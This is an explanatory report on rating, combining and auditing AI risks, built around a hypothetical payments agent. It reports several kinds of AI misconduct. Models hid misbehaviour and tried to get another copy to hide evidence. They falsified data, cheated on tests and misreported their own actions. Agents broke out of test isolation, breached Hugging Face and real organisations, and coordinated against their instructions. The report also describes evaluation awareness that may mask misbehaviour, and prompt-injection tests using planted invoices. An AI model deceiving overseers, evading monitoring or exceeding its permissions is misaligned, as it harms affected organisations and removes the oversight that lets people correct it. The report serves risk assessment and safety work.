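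A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well because it expects a grade, or recklessly because it thinks nothing in a simulation can cause harm. In the UK tests, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, those 60 runs would be much weaker evidence about real use. But the institute points out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly declared that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then went beyond their task.

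OpenAI tried to check whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behaviour. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had stated such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is good evidence that stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, but it can't rule out awareness that Astra never wrote down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always state its awareness.

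Apollo's own results looked even better. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because evaluation awareness was high and it had only three days for testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment for a similar reason. A company in this position should mark the rating as unsupported, because readers will take a low score to mean that the tests found low risk.

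METR warned in June that it might become more concerned if later models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaved less in most tests and expressed more awareness of being tested. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at evading detection, so a falling rate of detected misbehaviour is a weak reason to lower a loss-of-control score unless the company can show that its detection hasn't got worse.

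### Uncertain uplift

Uplift is hard to measure directly because a proper experiment needs volunteers, a laboratory and months of work. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, one group worked on biology tasks with AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core set of tasks, which four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) did. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the internet group, a standard statistical test would not have ruled out chance.

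In a later analysis that pooled the separate tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. It would be misleading for a company to quote the main outcome as "no uplift" or the later estimate as "40% uplift". In a scenario model, it should enter the whole range.

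The trial also provides little evidence about current models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Developers therefore rely on written tests, like the ones OpenAI used for Astra, and assume that a model that answers well would help a novice in the laboratory. The trial gives some reason to doubt this assumption, but it is too small and too old to refute it.

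### What the incidents of 2026 add

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The main model was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (reported by Anadolu Agency).

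These events are the first real record for loss-of-control entries. An entry on the risk that an agent might attack an outsider's systems to finish a task can now cite cases from two developers. Before 2026, a manager could dismiss that risk as speculation.

The earlier assessments had described the behaviour fairly well. Anthropic said in its card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that it was aware they were transgressive. Anthropic also rated the model's behaviour as better aligned than that of other developers' models. METR reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR also said OpenAI had told it about attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Neither document showed how often such behaviour would reach a real organisation, because that also depends on how well the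 company isolates its tests.

METR was less accurate about the safeguards. It was reassured that OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring had caught these problems, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. That reassurance now looks too strong. The behaviour behind the July breach had already emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, as CyberScoop (2026) reported. OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). However, METR's point was about catastrophic misalignment, which the incident doesn't settle, and it had said that an ordinary test before release could not show whether models were learning to evade monitoring.

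OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident. If so, a residual score for the released product could be accurate and still leave out the danger, because the breach happened during testing, when safeguards were reduced. A developer needs a separate entry for its own tests, scored with the safeguards that are on during them.

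To turn incidents into a likelihood, a company would need to know how many comparable runs had no incident, and that number is mostly unknown. One breach in 1,000 evaluations would be alarming, while one in 10 million might call only for better isolation. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, says about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, but they can't be counted as separate runs because they were exchanging messages and so did not act independently. For a yearly likelihood, the July breach is closer to one event than to hundreds.

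The record is also incomplete. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which covered the period from 26 June to 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only the last week of that period. Even the longer period began well after the behaviour emerged in May. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents, and a risk register would need most of the facts they would establish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, those facts are which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further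 in other circumstances.

OpenAI has used the incident to design new tests. In one, an agent on a browsing task finds a simulated message board that contains instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. Such tests are useful, but they check for a failure that has already happened, and the next incident may look quite different.

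The incidents provide little evidence about catastrophes, because the breaches disclosed so far fall far short of the Illinois threshold for a catastrophic risk. Large tests don't supply the missing evidence either. In the 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI saw no flags of the highest severity, which it reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. That is about 1 in 18,000 for these tests, so a million such tasks could still produce around 55 of these events. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI's monitor would recognise every one.

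One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the July incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That may be right, but it can't be converted into a probability. A company should raise its estimate of the likelihood of small unauthorised breaches, keep a wide range for catastrophic ones, and drop any argument for a low score that assumed agents would not work together against their instructions.

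### The case for imperfect tests

Even flawed tests can reveal large changes. On the same ARC harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by the settings. The payments company can use its own tests in the same way. Its agent obeyed 3 of 200 planted documents. A rise to 12 after an update would probably be real, but a rise to 6 could easily be chance.

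A successful attack in a test is also strong evidence of a model's ability. If a model breaks into a hardened system, it has the ability to do so, even if the test was flawed.

Rankings are less reliable when models are close. METR's usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, below Claude Mythos Preview, at at least 16 hours, but counting cheating as success puts Sol far ahead. Li and colleagues likewise found that the choice of real-use transcripts could change how models ranked in tests of awareness.

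A ranking also doesn't show whether a risk is acceptable. It may help the payments company choose the safer of two models, but both could exceed the company's risk tolerance. To compare a model with a limit, the company needs an estimate of the actual rate, and that estimate is much more sensitive than the ranking to the scoring rule, the harness and the wording of the task.

### What to record with each score

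Attaching a short record to every test result makes these problems easier to manage. The payments company might write the following record, with invented details, for its entry on hidden instructions.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, tested on 1 October 2026 |
| Tools and permissions | Reads uploaded invoices; can change shop records and code |
| Safeguards during the test | None; the 48-hour hold on payouts was off |
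| Elicitation | Two security engineers spent three days writing 200 planted invoices; one attempt with each |
| Scoring rule | Any change to a bank account counts as a failure, even if the agent reports it afterwards |
| Result | 3 of 200, or 1.5%; 95% range 0.3% to 4.3% |
| Signs of test awareness | The agent called the invoice a test in 6 runs |
| Expiry | 1 November 2026, or any change to the model, tools, instructions or safeguards |

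The range matters more than the 1.5%. If attackers sent 1,000 such invoices a year, the agent might obey between 3 and 43 of them. This range accounts only for chance variation in the test results. An attacker more skilful than the two engineers could succeed more often, so the company should record how hard the engineers tried and widen the range if they had little time.

The line on awareness helps a reader judge whether the result will hold in real use. The UK AI Security Institute already measures awareness alongside behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), it tested whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the test from real deployment.

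An expiry date keeps an old score from staying in force by default. A yearly review would be too slow for a frontier model, because Astra followed METR's report on its predecessor by only ten weeks. After the expiry date, the register should show the score as expired until somebody renews it, and the owner should have to explain any decision that still relies on it.

After a change, the company can first rerun the same 200 invoices, because only an identical test gives a fair comparison with the old result. It should also write some new invoices each time, because the developer may have trained the updated model on similar attacks. The agent could then pass the old test but still be easy to fool with a new trick.

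## Combining scores and deciding on release

After rating each risk and recording the evidence, a company must decide whether to go ahead with the system. It compares each residual risk with the tolerance it set beforehand, allowing a safety margin, and then accepts the risk, reduces it, restricts the system's use or stops.

### Setting the limit first

Suppose the payments company wrote down two limits before it tested its agent. The total expected loss to everyone affected, across the whole register, must stay below €2 million a year. No event that would cost more than €100 million may have a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000.

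With safeguards in place, the data leak has an expected loss of about €0.05 million a year, and the agent's action beyond its authorised scope has one of about €1.1 million. If the other four entries add €0.4 million, the total is about €1.6 million, which is acceptable. But the agent's action also has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a €500 million loss. That probability is 20 times the limit for large events, so the company can't launch the agent as it is.

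Without a written limit for large events, a manager who wanted to launch could have pointed to the €1.6 million and called the agent affordable. CSET sees the EU Code as a safeguard against this, since it lets providers choose their own limits but requires them to do so in advance.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents instead of leaving it to individual companies, as Ziosi and colleagues note in the 2026 survey. They also describe a technique called risk-bearing capacity, which estimates how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This is a sensible way to set a financial limit but a poor way to limit harm to others, because a richer payments company could accept more fraud against the shops it serves.

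### The safety margin

An estimate just below the limit isn't good enough if it could easily be wrong. The Code, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a margin that allows for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for abilities the assessment may have missed, and for people or the model itself getting round the safeguards. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a company that keeps its old estimates can use its own record of errors. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

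The payments company could set a factor for each kind of trouble and multiply the factors to get its margin. With 2 for changes before the next review, 2 for weak testing and 2.5 for safeguards that work less well than expected, the margin is 2 × 2 × 2.5 = 10. The best estimate of the chance of a large event then has to be below 1 in 100,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000. The factors are guesses, but listing them separately lets people dispute a specific one, for example by arguing that 2 is too low for weak testing.

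Developers that use capability thresholds need a different kind of margin, so that they act before a model reaches the threshold. On the virus-packaging test for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI's threshold was 0.600 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528. A 20% margin would have lowered the trigger to 0.48, and both Astra and its predecessor would have crossed it. One test wouldn't settle the rating, but the example shows why a developer might be reluctant to adopt a margin. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the margin when they apply their thresholds.

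### As low as reasonably practicable

A single limit gives a company no reason to reduce a risk further once the risk is below the limit. Engineers therefore often use two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If the risk is between the two limits, the operator must make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means that reducing it further would take an unreasonable amount of money, time or effort.

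Suppose the payments company's risk from hidden instructions lies between its two limits. Phoning every shop that changes its bank account would cost €30,000 a year and prevent an expected €200,000 in losses. Under ALARP, the company should make the calls even though the risk is already tolerable. If reading every uploaded invoice by hand would cost €4 million and prevent another €20,000 in expected losses, the company can decline and record why.

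ALARP is harder to apply to frontier models. The main burden of a safeguard is often delay, and the developer itself estimates how large that burden is. A safeguard that is impractical now may also be commercially available within months, so a decision to reject it needs an expiry date. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high. For catastrophic risks, a company should therefore rely mainly on the upper limit and not use a cost calculation to justify exceeding it.

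### Combining several risks

A board usually wants a single answer about a system that has many risks. Suppose a company rates four risk domains on a scale of 1 to 10 and gets 2, 2, 2 and 9. The table compares three ways of combining these scores.

| Rule | Result | When it is defensible | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average or weighted sum | 3.75 with equal weights | The scores share a unit, such as euros, and the same people bear the losses | One severe risk among mild ones |
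| Worst score | 9 | A first sorting of systems, to decide which need a closer look | The number and size of the other risks |
| Single-risk veto | Stop, if that domain's limit is below 9 | The harm is so severe or irreversible that gains elsewhere can't make up for it | Small risks that add up |

The average is easy to lower. If the company adds six harmless domains that each score 2, the average drops from 3.75 to 2.7 even though the dangerous domain hasn't changed. Weights help only if they are very uneven. To push the weighted average of the original four scores above an overall limit of 5, the dangerous domain would need more than 43% of the total weight.

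The veto and the worst score both miss how small risks add up. Suppose a system has 20 independent risks, each with a 1% chance of happening in a year, and the company accepts any risk with up to a 2% chance. Every risk passes, but the chance that at least one happens that year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

That figure is correct only if the risks are independent. If all 20 have the same cause, such as a faulty model update, the chance that any of them occurs is only 1%, but they would all occur together. At €1 million per event, the expected loss is €0.2 million a year in both cases, but the shared cause creates a 1% chance of losing €20 million at once, which a small company might not survive. The register should therefore show which entries share a cause.

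*A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz et al., 2024) examined twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes. Most gave only general advice on combining risks. The few with a definite rule took the highest score, averaged the scores, or added some groups of scores and subtracted others. None of these rules adjusted the weights to the application, although a lack of transparency matters more in a system that helps doctors diagnose strokes than in one that estimates charging times for electric cars.

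Schmitz and colleagues recommend that experts in each field set the weights for a particular use, and that companies be allowed to deviate if they justify it. This would make it harder for a manager to choose convenient weights after seeing the scores. The approach suits the payments company better than a frontier developer, whose model has no single use.

Established risk management also allows trade-offs between risks. Under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", a company may accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. The payments company could reasonably accept slightly more wrong advice to shops in exchange for far fewer mistakes in the same shops' records. It would be much harder to justify accepting more fraud against cardholders for the benefit of the shops.

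Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole frontier model unacceptable. The Code nearly answers this by requiring signatories to determine whether each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable. CSET understands this to mean that a provider should release a model only when all of them are. The Code gives no formula for the overall risk, and there may not be a good one, because deaths from a weapon and a loss of public trust have no common unit. A sound approach is to block release if any severe risk is unacceptable, and then add up the remaining risks that share a unit.

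### Who proposes, challenges and signs

The person who runs a product usually knows it best and has the most to gain from a launch, so she should propose the decision but not approve it. At the payments company, the product manager could submit the ratings and a recommendation. The head of risk, who has no launch targets, would challenge them. The chief executive would then sign off on ordinary risks, and the board on any that could cost over €100 million. The record should include any objection that the chief executive or board overruled.

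The Code describes a similar separation of roles, which it presumes to be sufficient. The executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their risk management and must not also be responsible for research or product development. A board committee oversees the process, and internal auditors check whether it is adequate. The Code doesn't specify who signs off on a release, but the company must tell the AI Office how it decided and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

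Independent risk staff can do little without time and information. A head of risk who first sees the results two days before a launch can't challenge much, so the Code requires boards to oversee whether risk staff have enough people, money, information and computing power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them, so it is somewhat unclear which decisions reach either body.

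### Recent decisions by developers

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, Axios reported that month. OpenAI restricted access because it had rated Astra's cybersecurity capability Critical.

The decision on its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, rested on different evidence. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. But it was less consistently honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

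OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level for either behaviour, so its main ratings would not have blocked this model. In effect, OpenAI applied a single-risk veto to alignment. That was probably right, but comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak standard by itself, because the same model might have passed if the older one had been less honest. Outsiders could check the decision more easily if OpenAI had published in advance a limit on how often a model can misreport its actions.

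Zeff described the release as scrapped, while Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026) described a slower rollout. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It had already released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A deployer choosing that version should ask how it performed on the two behaviours that held back GPT-6.1.

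Companies can change the conditions under which they would stop development. Anthropic's earlier policy included a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the February 2026 version dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may simply let a less careful one take the lead. But the decision then depends on competitors' progress as well as the risk, so two models with the same residual risk could be treated differently.

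On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks for staffing and technical changes. Amodei called that delay proactive and said it wasn't a response to a particular risk, which suggests that management used its own judgement and wasn't acting on a score that had crossed a limit. Managers should be free to be more cautious than their scores require, but a voluntary pause is easy to end early unless the company has said what must be finished first.

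Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the risk, as Anthropic said in response to an Axios investigation that Exame and Inc. Russia summarised. Staff still use the model, and models can do harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ziosi and colleagues warned in the 2026 survey that companies may largely lack rules for using models internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened theirs. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to escape from the test environment to check that it is secure.

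The Axios investigation drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some researchers feared that commercial interests and competition could influence release decisions, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that the leading companies agree in advance on a level of ability beyond which further progress would require extra safety guarantees. A shared limit would weaken the argument that a pause only helps rivals, but the companies have made no binding agreement.

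### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the payments company, the main claim might be that the agent can safely answer shops' questions and update their records, without access to code, until 1 March 2027. Three smaller claims would support it:

- The agent can't switch off the fraud check, because its account has no permission to change the payment code. As evidence, two engineers tried to make the change from that account and failed.
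- Hidden instructions can't divert a payout before the shop has a chance to object, because the company holds the first payout to a new account for 48 hours. The evidence would be the share of shops that read the warning email in time.
- Staff can shut the agent down within ten minutes. They did so in an unannounced drill.

The case lets a reader see which claims lack support. If nobody knows how many shops read the email within 48 hours, the second claim is unsupported, which a score of 6 would not show. The case also helps with risks too rare to measure, because the company can take an afternoon to examine the claim that the agent has no route to the payment code.

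According to Ziosi and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use such arguments for particular risks, and OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026. Some researchers want developers to go further and argue that the chance of a catastrophe stays below a limit for as long as a model is in use.

Critics reply that engineers designed safety cases for mature technology. They are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and they can't rule out a danger nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a polished argument may then create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe consequences. The objection is strong against a case covering everything a frontier model might do, but much weaker against a case for a single agent with a short list of permissions.

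A company can reduce the problem by having a second team write the strongest case against release. A safety case still needs a risk tolerance to define "safe enough" and test results as evidence, so it works better alongside ratings than in place of them.

### What a deployer can do

The payments company can't retrain the model, but if a risk exceeds its limit, the company can remove permissions from the agent, require human approval, change supplier or not deploy the agent. ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts safer design ahead of protective devices, and both ahead of warnings to users, on the assumption that protection built into a product is more likely to last. By that order, the company should consider removing permissions first.

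The calculation for the agent's action beyond its scope leads to the same conclusion. The yearly chance of the €500 million loss is 0.9% before safeguards. To reduce it to 1 in 10,000, the engineers would have to stop about 99% of the dangerous changes, or about 99.9% with the safety margin of 10. They stopped 3 of 4 in the company's test. Removing the agent's access to the payment code is a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's alertness, but the company would lose automatic repairs to that code.

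Human approval is more useful for rare, important decisions. If the agent changes 2,000 records a day and each check takes two minutes, checking every change takes about 67 hours of staff time a day. The company might require approval only when the agent changes a bank account or shortens a payout delay.

Switching to another supplier's model may help if the problem is the model's own behaviour, such as editing files outside its task. But the new model needs the same tests, and a drop from four unauthorised edits to one in 300 trials could be chance. Switching wouldn't help against a fraudster who buys an established shop.

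If the company doesn't deploy the agent, it keeps the risks of its current help desk, which fraudsters already try to deceive. It should compare the options under several plausible conditions, such as twice as many attacks or a filter that stops only half of the leaks. An option that stays within the limits under all of these conditions is preferable to one that looks best on a single estimate.

### Events that should reopen a rating

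A decision to go ahead is valid only for the system and conditions that the company assessed. The payments company already reopens a rating at its expiry date and after any change to the model, tools or permissions. The Code's grounds for updating a Model Report suggest several more occasions, so the company should also reopen a rating when:

- the agent gets more computing time for each task;
- the company uses the agent for a new purpose, connects it to another system or greatly increases the volume of work;
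- the agent, or a similar system elsewhere, causes a serious incident or a near miss;
- someone finds a way round a safeguard, or staff stop applying it;
- a better test appears, or the company discovers a fault in an old one;
- one of the conditions in the original justification no longer holds.

When a signatory to the Code deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Near misses deserve as much attention as incidents, because they are more common and the company can learn from them before anyone is harmed.

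### Scores bent towards a decision

Scores lose their value when managers decide to launch first and then adjust the ratings to fit. This can happen without anyone lying, because a team under pressure may find honest reasons to lower a doubtful rating but never look for reasons to raise one.

The simplest way to make a model pass a risk limit is to change the limit after seeing the result. A manager can also split one risk with a 4% chance into four entries of 1%, so that each passes a 2% limit. She can count an untested safeguard as fully effective or compare the model with a more dangerous rival. Repeating a test until the model passes is harder to notice. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a team that runs the test seven times has a 52% chance of getting at least one pass to report.

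An auditor should first check that the company set its limits before it had the results, and had the results before it announced the launch. The Code requires a dated log of changes to both the Framework and the Model Report, which makes this check easier. The auditor can then request every test run, including the failures, and recalculate the decision using the pessimistic end of each range. She should also add up entries that share a cause and a harm, in case someone has split one risk into several.

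The auditor can also look for patterns across the register. If nine entries have estimated losses between €90 million and €100 million, and none between €100 million and €110 million, the owners probably kept their estimates just below the board's threshold. If reviewers lowered 12 ratings in the month before launch and raised none, the auditor should ask what new evidence they had. There may be a good reason, such as a safeguard that engineers finished and tested that month.

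The auditor should also ask for an example of a rating that delayed or changed a launch, and speak privately to the people who objected. An anonymous survey can show whether staff feel safe raising concerns, which the Code lists as a sign of a healthy risk culture. If 30 assessments in a row ended in a launch on the planned date, the company may have been careful or lucky, but the auditor has good reason to check whether anybody could have stopped a launch.

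## Ratings, audits and certificates from outside

A company's own account of its risks is easier to trust if an outsider has checked it. Some outsiders grade how well a company manages risk, usually from its published documents. Auditors check whether a company does what its policies or the law require. Certifiers confirm that a product, or the way a company runs its AI work, met a written standard at the time of the assessment.

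### Grades for twelve safety frameworks

The most detailed grades come from SaferAI, the non-profit behind the scenario method for cyberattacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies that had published the safety frameworks they promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

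The study's 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular one.

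The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that much better frameworks are feasible now. They also call their criteria aspirational, so a score of 34% is not equivalent to a failing grade.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Nine scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI had done better in an early version of its framework, which included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk. The median score for plans to control a misaligned model was only 6%.

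### From policy text to 16%

OpenAI's score for risk tolerance shows how the method works. Its framework roughly quantifies severe harm in deaths and dollars, but doesn't specify what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

| What the study looks for | OpenAI's score | Share of the risk tolerance score |
|---|---|---|
| A tolerance described at least in words, for all risks | 50% | 26.7% |
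| A scenario combined with a probability | 10% | 26.7% |
| Severity and probability, both in numbers | 0% | 26.7% |
| Public consultation or guidance from regulators | 0% | 10% |
| Reasons for departing from other industries' norms | 0% | 10% |

OpenAI's weighted average for risk tolerance is 16%. Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the score for risk analysis and evaluation, which is a quarter of the total, so it contributes 1.4 points to OpenAI's overall 33%.

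Suppose OpenAI added one sentence for each risk, such as "we accept less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage". It would then get full marks on the first three rows, raising its total by 5.6 points to about 39%, well ahead of Anthropic, without changing any safeguards. A recklessly high probability would earn the same marks, because Stelling and colleagues score whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good.

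The weights also partly explain why no company reached 25%. A company that described its risk tolerance perfectly in words but gave no numbers, and met neither of the last two criteria, would score only 27%. Meta came closest, with 22%, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. The finding that no company states how much risk it accepts is solid, but the percentages depend on how many rows require numbers.

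### Changes in the order

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their published frameworks. Its 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, include results on safety benchmarks, protection for whistleblowers and military use of AI. Seven experts assessed evidence from before 3 June 2026, each grading only the domains they knew well and deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

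These are the five companies that both studies graded. The third column leaves out governance and weights the other three groups equally.

| Company | Framework score | Framework score without governance | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | C+ (2.66) | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | D+ (1.32) | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% | C (2.01) | C |
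| xAI | 16% | 16% | F (0.65) | D |

Anthropic leads the framework study only because of its governance score, which was 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Governance makes up 25% of the total, and if it made up less than about 19%, OpenAI would come first. G42, an Emirati company, would fall from third to fifth if governance didn't count at all.

Meta scores just above Google DeepMind in the framework study but well below it in the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework sets out threat scenarios and describes how it will monitor released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index also counts things like safety research, but this broader scope can't fully explain the gap, because the index's experts put Google DeepMind slightly ahead on frameworks alone, using indicators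 that SaferAI had developed. Either the two groups of graders judged similar text differently, or the companies' documents had changed between the two assessments.

Scores also depend on which companies are included. Six companies that made the Seoul promise, including Mistral, never published a framework, so the framework study gives them no score. Cohere, which did publish one, comes last. A company can therefore avoid a low score in the study by not publishing a framework. The index avoids this problem and gives Mistral an F.

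The index has a different weakness, in that its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could manage its risks well and still disagree with that call. The institute also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't recalculate the result using different weights within a domain.

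Both studies give a buyer only indirect evidence about the product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index grades don't certify how safely a model performs in production. The payments company can't use a C+ to estimate the chance that its agent will switch off a fraud check.

### What an auditor can add

A grader who only reads documents can't tell whether a company follows them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI still scored 75% for its commitment to report risks publicly. A draft of the framework also included capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests. xAI dropped those thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after the model.

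The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a similar limit. It has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it leaves out some important practices, such as spending on the security of model files, because companies rarely disclose them. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

An auditor with access to staff and internal records can do better, but a lot depends on what the auditor checks. Suppose the payments company requires an engineer to approve every change to the payment code. The auditor samples 200 changes, finds an approval for each one and reports full compliance. Yet in the company's own test, the engineers had approved one of the agent's four unauthorised edits. To find that weakness, the auditor would have to plant some dangerous changes and count how many the engineers stopped.

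Companies tend to promise the easier kind of audit, which checks whether they follow their own procedures. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the one Stelling and colleagues graded, commits to outside reviews about once a year but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 has the highest score for external audit, 90%, and its annual audits also check compliance with its own framework. The Illinois audits will do the same from 2028. None of the twelve companies commits to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

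An auditor that the company chooses and pays may lose a client by writing a harsh report, and its competitors can offer a quicker and gentler audit. A regulator could reduce this pressure by appointing the auditor for a fixed term and receiving the full report directly. Without such a rule, the payments company could at least have its auditor report to the board instead of to the manager who wants the launch. Readers also need to know about other ties, so the Future of Life Institute now asks companies whether their outside evaluators depend on them financially or commercially, or have a role in their governance.

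### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An accredited audit firm collects evidence and writes the report each year. AIUC runs the technical tests itself every quarter.

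AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes a case similar to the payments company's. An agent might make an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The controls are a list of approved tools, limits on the size or rate of transactions, a log of every tool call and, optionally, human approval for sensitive actions. Testers then try to get the agent to act without authority, read restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The customer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

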